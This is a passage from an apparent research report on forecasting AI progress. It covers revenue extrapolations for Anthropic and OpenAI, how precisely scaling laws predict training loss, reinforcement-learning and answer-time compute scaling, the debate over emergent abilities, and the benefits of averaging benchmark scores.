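Simple extrapolation also did well. Epoch AI calculated that since each company first reached $1 billion in annualised revenue, Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. If those rates continued, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI around the middle of 2026, and by August it was well ahead. Epoch AI had warned that this was an aggressive way to forecast, because fast growth often slows as companies get bigger and both companies reportedly expected slower growth in 2026.

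| Company | End of 2025 | Trend forecast | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (end of October) | $9 billion | $61 billion | $81 billion |
| OpenAI (end of November) | $21 billion | $64 billion | $50 billion |
| Total | $30 billion | $126 billion | $131 billion |

The trend predicted total revenue more accurately than revenue for Anthropic or OpenAI alone, consistent with the usual claim about totals. It was $20 billion too low for Anthropic and $14 billion too high for OpenAI, but these errors mostly cancelled out, so its total was about 4% too low. One possible reason is that some customers chose Anthropic over OpenAI, which would change each company's revenue more than the total.

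A more recent trend would have given a worse forecast. You and Bye calculated that combined revenue grew at a rate of 7.5-fold a year between January and August 2026. Three more months at that rate would have taken it from $105 billion to about $174 billion. OpenAI's revenue then stayed flat for two months, and its quarterly results were nearly 20% below the company's own projections, even though OpenAI knows far more about its sales than any outside forecaster.

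Revenue figures are also less certain than they look. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, but annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the same time according to EconoTimes' figures. The lower figure fits better with The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, because $10 billion a quarter is $40 billion a year. The higher one may include newly signed contracts.

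Adding up the companies' revenue is also a problem because Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud providers differently. Anthropic counts everything customers pay, while OpenAI counts only its own share. The total therefore depends partly on which company makes the sale, and some of Anthropic's lead comes from this difference in accounting.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's own longer-range revenue projections were too low. The Information reported an optimistic projection by the two companies of $85 billion in combined revenue by 2027. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $10 billion and Anthropic took in $16.8 billion (Dina 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*), already a combined pace of about $107 billion a year. OpenAI should also comfortably pass its internal goal of $30 billion for 2026.

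Some outside critics were too cautious as well. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, put the leading AI company's 2027 revenue at $140 billion. *Comments on “AI 2027”* took this as a forecast for OpenAI and called it implausible, since OpenAI didn't expect to pass $125 billion until 2029. A reply on the blog Second Thoughts later noted that actual revenue was ahead of the scenario's predictions. Anthropic, now the leading company, would need to grow its revenue by a factor of 1.7 to reach $140 billion.

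Revenue forecasts for 2025 and 2026 have been off by about four or five months at a lead time of a year, slightly better than the survey's forecasts for Cybench and SWE-bench. But a forecast of training costs did worse than one for the MATH benchmark, relative to its lead time. The XPT's superforecasters were 2.8 years behind on a training cost question due in just over two years, while the Hypermind crowd was about three years behind on a MATH question due in four. The first published MATH scores gave forecasters almost no trend to use. Training costs had been rising along a fairly steady trend since 2009, but the superforecasters assumed it was about to end.

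## How precisely can a lab predict training loss?

Outsiders have struggled to forecast how much developers will spend on a training run, but several developers have predicted a model's final loss to within 1%, though a 1% error in loss is bigger than it sounds. Predicting loss is easier for developers than forecasting the best FrontierMath score is for anyone, because developers choose the model's size, data and training method, while a benchmark forecaster has to guess what every lab will do.

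### From small models to a large one

Developers make these predictions with a scaling law, a formula that they fit to the losses of smaller models. The best-known version comes from DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A/N^a is the loss from having too small a model, and B/D^b is the loss from having too little data. Both shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly.

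DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. It then fitted the formula's five constants to the measured losses and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

To predict the loss of a larger model, one only has to put in its size and data. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

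1. 70 billion to the power of 0.34 is about 4,870, and 406.4 / 4,870 = 0.083.
2. 1.4 trillion to the power of 0.28 is about 2,520, and 410.7 / 2,520 = 0.163.
3. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94.

That is a perplexity of about 6.9.

### Errors in the Chinchilla fit

These constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from the colours in a published chart, refitted the formula for Epoch AI, and found two mistakes. DeepMind had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical 100 billion tokens. DeepMind had also averaged the errors across models instead of adding them up, which made its search for the best-fitting constants stop too early. DeepMind's researchers confirmed the second mistake.

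| Constants | E | A | a | B | b | Loss for Chinchilla | Loss with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.92 | 1.81 |
| Epoch AI's correction | 1.8172 | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 2085.4 | 0.3658 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

The last column assumes ten times as many parameters (N) and ten times as much data (D). Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so this takes 100 times the compute.

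The three predictions for Chinchilla are within 3% of each other, partly because the rounding raised the prediction while the other mistake lowered it. But with 100 times the compute, the published constants predict a loss of 1.81, which is below the corrected formula's floor of 1.8172 for any amount of compute.

The fits also imply different ways to divide compute between model size and training data. With DeepMind's constants, a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while with the corrected ones it should train on about 20. DeepMind had used 20, in line with two other methods in the same paper, so the faulty fit did little practical harm. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed the paper's overall advice.

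DeepMind's stated uncertainty was further off than its predictions. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify the paper's narrow ranges for how to divide compute between parameters and data. Even the corrected constants are imprecise, with a standard error of 1,293 on B and 0.03 on E.

The corrected formula can also be used to convert errors in loss into compute and time. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor and only the remaining 0.16 can be reduced with more compute. A 1% error in the total is an eighth of that remainder, and lowering the loss by that much takes about twice the compute. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so it doubles in about five months. A 1% error in loss is therefore about as large as the AI Digest respondents' 4.9-month error on 2025 revenue. A 0.2% error is equivalent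 to about 15% more compute, or one month of growth.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known advance prediction is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). To predict GPT-4's loss, OpenAI fitted a simpler formula, L = aC^b + c, where C is training compute and c is the floor, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The smallest used about a ten-billionth, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), so the fit covered a millionfold range.

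OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from the run. It predicted the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. The report's chart shows GPT-4's loss on the predicted curve, but OpenAI described the accuracy only as "high" and didn't disclose the model's compute or size, so outsiders couldn't check much. One forecaster, who had predicted a loss of 1.87 for GPT-4 on general text, could compare this only with an estimate of 1.85 inferred from GPT-4's MMLU score (*Retrospective on GPT predictions after the release of GPT-4*).

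OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks. It assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) would fall as a power of compute. This average is infinite if a model never solves one of the problems, so the method works only for problems that even the small models sometimes solve. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty.

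OpenAI recorded its predictions before training finished. The report shows a very accurate prediction for the third-easiest group of problems and describes the others as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. These predictions covered only a selected part of one benchmark, and they don't show that OpenAI could have predicted when GPT-4 would solve problems that its small models never solved.

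The report gives an example of a trend that did not continue. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model judges whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, in cases where a good bet happened to lose or a bad one happened to win. Larger models had been doing worse on this task than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. OpenAI cited the reversal as evidence that some capabilities remain hard to predict.

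### Forecasts that anyone can check

Marin, a project run by the non-profit Open Athena, publishes its forecasts before its largest training runs finish. In May 2026, it released a family of models called Delphi. Marin had used runs with 300 times less compute to predict the loss of a model with 25 billion parameters to within 0.2%, according to the page for one of the Delphi models, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, cutting compute by a factor of 300 raises loss by about 14%, so a forecast of no change would have been much less accurate.

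Marin then switched to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that two such models, with 129 billion and 67 billion parameters, finished within 1% of their loss targets.

Marin's latest run, with 535 billion parameters, is a bigger test, but its result is harder to interpret. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a public prediction based on runs 300 times smaller. It calls the prediction a lower bound on performance because the team planned to keep improving the model during training, so a better result wouldn't count against the prediction. The model finished its initial training on 5 November. During the run, the team twice changed the mixture of data and twice lengthened the passages the model reads. Unless the forecast allowed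 for those changes, they will affect the comparison between the predicted and actual results.

Researchers have also reported small errors in other settings:

- *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) predicted the loss of a small model with unusually much training data to within 0.7%, using 300 times less compute.
- *InfoLaw* (2026) predicted losses for new mixtures of data and models of up to 7 billion parameters, with an average error of 0.15% and a maximum of 0.96%.
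- *Predict before you train* (2026) applied the method to particle physics data and predicted five later models with an average error of 0.26%.

All of these models are small by frontier standards. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model uses 23 billion parameters for each token and trained on 18 trillion tokens. Its training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 1/200 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

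### Why these predictions work

Training loss is an average over so many predictions that chance hardly affects it. Marin's largest model processed 46.1 million tokens at every step. If the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 3 and the tokens were independent, the average over one step would have a standard error of only 0.0004. Tokens in the same document aren't independent, so the real figure is higher. By comparison, a benchmark with 300 questions has a standard error of almost three percentage points when a model gets half of them right.

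Averaging also hides changes that would make a narrower measure harder to predict. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) point out that a smooth overall loss averages over kinds of text on which models improve at different rates. A model could suddenly learn to do something rare and valuable without visibly changing the average loss.

The small and large models also share one recipe and one distribution of data, and developers work hard to keep it that way. Dial preferred designs close to those of Marin's earlier runs, because the evidence that training would be stable would not have applied to a very different design. His team also spent the month before the launch looking for unexpected faults, including a calculation error that occasionally made part of the model collapse. So the forecast was accurate partly because the team put so much effort into making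 the model predictable.

By contrast, Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter model had many more sudden jumps in loss than its 8-billion-parameter model. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, recalls that the team had to change the model's design during training to rescue it.

### What can make them fail

Even if the recipe stays the same, several curves may fit the small models equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard Chinchilla method to four sets of real training runs. They looked for other constants that fitted at least as well as the method's own, and extended all the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is a difference of 1.6 to 3.1 years.

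Some of this disagreement arose because the standard search hadn't found the best fit. But in an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found a 75-fold disagreement even among fits within 1% of the best. Marin's 0.2% error doesn't contradict this, since one accurate forecast doesn't show that the data had ruled out inaccurate ones. Marin also fixes in advance how model size and data grow with compute, which probably makes its fit less ambiguous than one that estimates all five Chinchilla constants.

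*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) explains that small measurement errors also grow. A developer might train five models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and fit a straight line to their losses on logarithmic axes. If the developer extends that line to 10,000 times the largest model's compute, a 1% error in that model's loss changes the forecast by 1.4%. The forecast is even less certain if the developer must also estimate the floor, according to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026).

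The formula's constants can change with the dataset. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same kind of formula to results from a different collection of web text. Its constants give a loss of 2.02 for a model of Chinchilla's size, compared with 1.97 from Epoch AI's corrected fit. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024), Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues developed a way to translate losses from one dataset to another, but noted that researchers know less about this than about scaling on a single dataset. Because loss depends on the dataset, any proposal to cap models by perplexity also has to specify the text.

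Developers may also run short of new text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues found in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* that, with standard methods, a model trained repeatedly on the same data eventually overfits, memorising that data and getting worse on new text. The Chinchilla formula can't represent this, because it assumes that adding parameters always lowers the loss. When the researchers used much stronger safeguards against memorisation, the loss followed a power law again, but the changed training method needed a new curve.

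Better training methods can make an accurate scaling law out of date. Hall reports that Marin's first mixture-of-experts recipe was in theory 6.7 times as efficient as the Delphi recipe. A prediction for Marin's next model based on the Delphi law would have been wrong by the equivalent of about 14 months of growth in compute, even though a forecast based on that law had just proved accurate to 0.2%.

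The published record probably makes loss look more predictable than it is. Developers rarely reveal a prediction before they know the result, and they have little reason to publicise a failure. One exception is *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024), which describes two training methods whose losses diverged from the predicted curve after 10 and 30 times the compute. It adds that the conditions behind OpenAI's much longer extrapolation remain unclear. In 2023, OpenAI said it hoped that registering predictions before large training runs would become a common goal in the field.

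### Reinforcement learning

A forecast of training loss now covers less of what makes a model useful than it did for GPT-4. After a model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for this stage with o3 as with o1.

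The usual measure is the share of problems a model solves, which can't exceed 100%, so Khatri and colleagues used an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (midpoint / compute)^s)

The midpoint is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and s controls how steep the curve is. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, they fitted it to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000.

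These extrapolations are much shorter than those for training loss, reaching 2 and 2.8 times the compute instead of hundreds or thousands of times. They also predict the rest of a run from its first part, which is less useful to a developer deciding whether to start the run.

Predicting much further is hard because the early part of an S-curve contains little information about its ceiling. For example, two curves with s = 1 could have eventual gains of 40 and 80 percentage points, with midpoints of 10,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours respectively. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the gains are 3.6 and 3.8 points, a difference that random variation could easily hide. After 100,000 GPU-hours, they are 36 and 67 points.

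The ceiling also depends on technical choices. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% in one experiment by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. Three repeated runs of their best recipe gave ceilings within about two percentage points of each other, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain. They also found that some methods that look better with little compute do worse with more.

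*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the existing data almost perfectly. Their predictions were reliable up to twice the compute for mathematics and for the average across subjects, but less so for coding and planning. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) did extrapolate between models, from those with up to 32 billion parameters to one with 72 billion, only 2.25 times as large.

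Longer extrapolations may be possible with a different measure. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that agents' average reward didn't change smoothly with compute, but a version of the Elo rating used in chess did, and it could be extrapolated across a hundredfold increase in compute. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes the open software as immature and good public training data as very limited, so public tests on large language models may remain scarce.

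### Computation at answer time

A developer can also use more compute when a model answers a question, by letting it make more attempts or reason for longer. If the attempts are independent, a model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt will solve it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 2%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 87%.

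Predicting a benchmark score this way requires knowing p for every problem. If half the problems have p = 2% and the other half have p = 0, the score levels off at 50% however many attempts the model makes. A few dozen attempts per problem can't reliably distinguish the two groups. Someone also has to recognise the correct answer, which is easy for a computer-checked proof but much harder for a business plan.

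*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a formula for pass rates under repeated attempts. The paper's predictions of ordinary accuracy were off by less than three percentage points on average for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as the models used for fitting.

Longer reasoning is harder to fit into a single curve because it changes how performance improves during training. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on a model's output from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, the model's performance improved more slowly at first but had a higher ceiling. A curve fitted to the early part of the longer-output run predicted the rest correctly, but a curve from the shorter-output run would have put that ceiling too low.

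## Why can a task score jump while the loss falls smoothly?

A developer can predict a model's training loss to within 1% and still not know whether the model will add two three-digit numbers correctly. The loss falls smoothly as models grow, but scores on some tasks stay near chance and then rise sharply. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether the models change suddenly or only their scores do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still describes the question as contested, although experiments published since 2025 suggest that both happen.

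### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and lists dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better.

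Trend extrapolation fails on such tasks because extending a flat line of near-zero scores only predicts more of them. People can also mistake the flat line for a permanent limit. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and OpenAI suggested that the model's basic design might be to blame. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute, later beat chance without the redesign OpenAI had proposed.

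Wei and colleagues knew that strict scoring could hide gradual progress. On six of the emergent tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already falling among small models whose scores were flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because scores also jumped on tasks where the model only has to choose between options.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that scoring explained most of the jumps. Of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other requires the model to give its highest probability to the correct option. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted the wrong tokens in GPT-3's sums instead of marking each sum right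 or wrong, the jump became a smooth improvement. They also created jumps in image models' scores by making the scoring stricter.

### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring

Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p²⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
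|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.4 | 67% |

The loss here is −ln(p), so the chance of a perfect answer is e^(−20 × loss). Each time the loss halves, the new score is the square root of the old one. Starting from p = 0.80, repeatedly halving the loss raises the score from 1% to 11%, 33%, 57% and 76%, although the model does not change suddenly.

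Small tests make the rise look even sharper. At p = 0.70, a model has a 92% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, which would make it appear to have no ability. On 10,000 questions, it would get about eight right.

This explanation helps researchers understand a jump, but the jump still matters to a planner who cares about the whole answer. Someone who worries that a model could write working malware won't be much reassured that the number of faulty lines has fallen steadily. If the program needs every line to be right, the danger follows the last column of the table. Snell, Wallace and colleagues made this point in reply to the 2023 paper in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), noting that the measure policymakers care about may be inherently discontinuous. Schaeffer and colleagues had already written that they weren't ruling out real emergent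 abilities.

A planner could still get some warning of a jump by forecasting p and then calculating p²⁰, but the result depends on how the errors are distributed across problems. A model that gets 90% of tokens right on every problem solves 12% of the problems. A second model that gets 100% right on half of them and 80% on the rest also averages 90%, but it solves 51%. The second model's score is about four times as high, even though its average loss is slightly worse.

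Errors in long tasks also tend to cause more errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many steps a model could complete with a 50% chance of making no mistakes. If errors were independent and the model had the same accuracy p at every step, that number would be ln(0.5) / ln(p), or 34 steps at 98% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. The researchers then tested models on a very simple task, looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 steps, as it would with a constant accuracy of about 95%. A forecast based on first-step accuracy would therefore have been much too optimistic. The researchers found that a model becomes more likely to make a mistake when its earlier mistakes are in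 the text it is reading.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

The p²⁰ calculation can't explain jumps on multiple-choice tests, where an answer may be a single letter. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined how researchers turn a model's loss into a mark on these tests:

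1. They take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. This is the model's loss on that answer with the sign reversed.
2. They convert the logarithm back into an ordinary probability.
3. They divide it by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the correct option's share.
4. They mark the question right if the correct option has the largest share.

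The researchers used five families of models and twelve benchmarks to measure, for each question, how closely the result of each scoring step followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Converting the logarithm to a probability did not change the ranking of the models. But dividing that probability by the total for the listed options reduced the share of questions with such a high correlation to 40%, and marking the answers right or wrong reduced it further.

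The damage occurs because the last two steps depend on the wrong options as well as the correct one. An invented question shows how a better model can lose a mark:

| | Correct option | Wrong option 1 | Wrong option 2 | Wrong option 3 | Correct option's share | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 40% | Right |
| Larger model | 10% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 34% | Wrong |

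The remaining probability goes to text that isn't one of the options. The larger model gives the correct answer five times as much probability, so its loss on that answer is much lower. But it gives one of the wrong answers an even higher probability. A scaling law for the loss predicts the first column of numbers but not the next three.

In the real data, the probabilities of correct and wrong options usually rose together as compute increased. However, models that gave the correct option the same probability could differ by several orders of magnitude in the probabilities they gave the wrong ones. Averaging over questions doesn't simply cancel out these differences. Moving probability between wrong options changes the mark only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct option, so the effects aren't equal and opposite.

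These results also weaken the 2023 paper's suggestion that smoother scoring would probably make forecasts more accurate. That paper had made LaMDA's jumps disappear by switching to the Brier score, which gives credit for partial confidence. In the 2024 study, the Brier score followed compute no better than the correct option's share did, so a score can change smoothly and still be hard to predict.

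### Evidence that some jumps are real

Stricter evidence of sudden change comes from training the same model many times. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models to add long numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of its data. They then tested the models on numbers longer than any in the training data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that hadn't, with few in between. The groups remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure based on loss.

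As the models got larger, the chance of being in the successful group rose gradually. A developer who trains only one model of each size can't see this. If the chance is 20% at one size and 80% at the next, the developer will probably see a failure followed by a success and conclude that the ability requires the larger size. With another pair of runs, the developer might place the threshold somewhere else.

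Zhao and colleagues found a similar split on MMLU. They randomised the last layers of a small Qwen model and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When a tenth of the data was from MMLU, one group of models scored near 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they hadn't learned to answer in the required format. The other group scored 25% or more. So a jump on MMLU may partly reflect models learning the answer format, which would make it weak evidence of a sudden gain in knowledge.

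Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for when performance jumps during training. They used Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training, and had ten versions of each size, trained with different random seeds. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. All-or-nothing scoring can't have caused this jump, because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1. Some of the smallest models never learned the task, but all the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters did, and larger models tended to learn it earlier.

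The leap coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses for its next prediction. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the leap, that version could do most of what the later version could. This is good evidence that the patterns caused the improvement.

Their experiments also suggest how the overall loss can stay smooth. In an artificial task that required learning 16 separate rules, the loss for each part of the answer dropped suddenly, but the drops came at different times. A large language model presumably learns many thousands of things like these rules, so no single drop would stand out in its average loss.

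Results from public models are more encouraging for some tasks. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined results from about 100 models and found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed an S-curve predictable from weaker models. Some earlier charts had gaps with too few models to show the curve.

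### Predicting a score that hasn't started to rise

Snell and colleagues tried to predict the start of a jump using only models that still scored near chance. They finetuned these models, which means they trained them further on examples of the task. Finetuned models start to improve at a higher pretraining loss than models given only a few examples in the prompt, so researchers can see the rise begin in weaker models. With more finetuning data, the improvement starts at an even higher loss.

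The researchers finetuned versions of a model with 3 billion parameters on different amounts of data and, for each amount, found the loss at which performance started to improve. They fitted a curve to these points and extended it back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, to predict the loss at which an ordinary model would start to improve. They checked this prediction against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

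On all four benchmarks, the prediction was within 0.1 of the correct loss. That margin is larger than it sounds, since in another of the paper's examples, reducing the loss by 0.15 requires a model with 4.6 times as many parameters.

The predictions didn't reach very far ahead. The lead is the ratio between the compute of the first model to show the ability and that of the largest model used for the forecast:

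| Benchmark | What it tests | Compute ahead | Time at fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times | 11 months |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 3.9 times | 10 months |
| CoLA | Whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times | 5 months |

By comparison, OpenAI predicted part of GPT-4's HumanEval results from models with a thousandth of its compute, but those models could already solve some of the problems. Snell and colleagues also forecast scores on APPS, a harder programming benchmark on which the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 billion to 500 billion). They couldn't check this because Meta hadn't trained a LLaMA 2 model of that size.

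More recent methods look for partial progress without finetuning. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured how well models predicted each token of solutions written by an expert (a person or a stronger model). A model that can't solve a problem may still predict the crucial steps of a written solution. Using early results from a training run, this method predicted accuracy at up to 18 times the compute with about half the error of existing methods. The researchers also predicted how 18 reasoning models would rank on hard benchmarks. Their combined measures had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, compared with only 0.36 for loss on general web text.

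Better measures don't always produce better forecasts, though. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, also used the probability models gave to correct written solutions. The constants in their formula barely changed even when they fitted it to models with 100,000 times less compute than the target. But its predictions were about as accurate overall as those from a formula based on compute alone.

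Researchers may also be able to predict when an ability will appear during a single training run. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 tiny language models that differed only in their random seed, and watched for an internal component that usually forms before a model learns to copy repeated sequences. Watching for this component typically gave 975 training steps of warning, about 15% of the run, compared with 50 steps for the best alarm based on loss. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule before testing it on two new set-ups, where 19 of 20 outcomes fell within the predicted ranges.

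Howe also designed a language in which the component was useful for something else. The alarm went off in all ten runs where the model could never learn to copy, so he needed a second signal to prevent these false alarms. The method therefore requires understanding well how a particular ability develops, and so far it has only made successful forecasts for very small models.

### Other causes of jumps

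All of this applies when developers train similar models with more compute. The best score on a benchmark can also jump for reasons unrelated to the pretraining loss, and Minerva's result on MATH combined several of them.

A new training method can change what a model does with the knowledge it already has. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained model that underlies DeepSeek-V3. On the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that V3 failed within four steps when it had to answer immediately, while R1 could complete more than 100. Part of the gain came from R1 writing out its reasoning, which takes more computation, but reinforcement learning had trained it to do this effectively. Even a perfect forecast of V3's pretraining loss would not have predicted the difference.

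More computation at answer time can raise a model's score without changing the model. In their 2025 study, Schaeffer and colleagues let Pythia models make up to 10,000 attempts at each GSM8K problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. With one attempt, the fitted curve levelled off at roughly 14% as training compute increased. With 100 or more, the curve had no such limit. Forecasts for up to 100 attempts were reliable when the largest model used for fitting had at least a hundredth of the target model's compute, but forecasts for 10,000 attempts needed about a thirtieth.

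A better prompt can greatly improve large models' scores without helping small models. Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Wei and colleagues report that, on maths word problems, it beat an ordinary prompt only for LaMDA models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Anyone who had tried it only on smaller models would have had good reason to abandon it. Scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in stages, could mislead forecasters in the same way if they only help models that are already fairly reliable.

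Sometimes the models already had an ability that earlier tests failed to detect. Small GPT-3 models seemed unable to do arithmetic, but in 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues gave them many more questions and found that every model they tested was above chance. A benchmark record can also be out of date, as the Cybench score in the AI Digest's survey was, in which case part of the next recorded jump has already happened.

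## Does averaging over many tasks make scores easier to predict?

Averaging makes scores easier to predict, because scores on different tasks jump at different times and many of a forecaster's errors cancel out. In tests that hide the results of larger models, the error for an average has been about a third of the error for a single task, or less. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from task to task, so if a forecaster misjudges AI progress as a whole, most of the scores will still be off in the same direction.

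### Predicting larger models from smaller ones

David Owen of Epoch AI made the best-known comparison in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). He gathered several developers' results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and fitted S-curves relating scores to training compute. Developers often train small models on extra data because small models are cheaper to run, so he first converted each model's compute into the smallest amount that would give the same loss under the Chinchilla formula. He then predicted the scores of models with ten times as much compute as those used in the fit. His predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks from the collection, and by about 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks.

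If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes 17 months. Forecasting scores 17 months ahead is probably harder than Owen's test, because a forecaster also has to guess how much training methods will improve. The models in Owen's test also came from families that gain different amounts from the same compute, which makes any curve through all of them less accurate.

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* avoids that problem, because its researchers trained all the models themselves. They related a model's average error rate on 17 tasks to its loss with a simple formula:

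error rate = c − k × e^(−g × loss)

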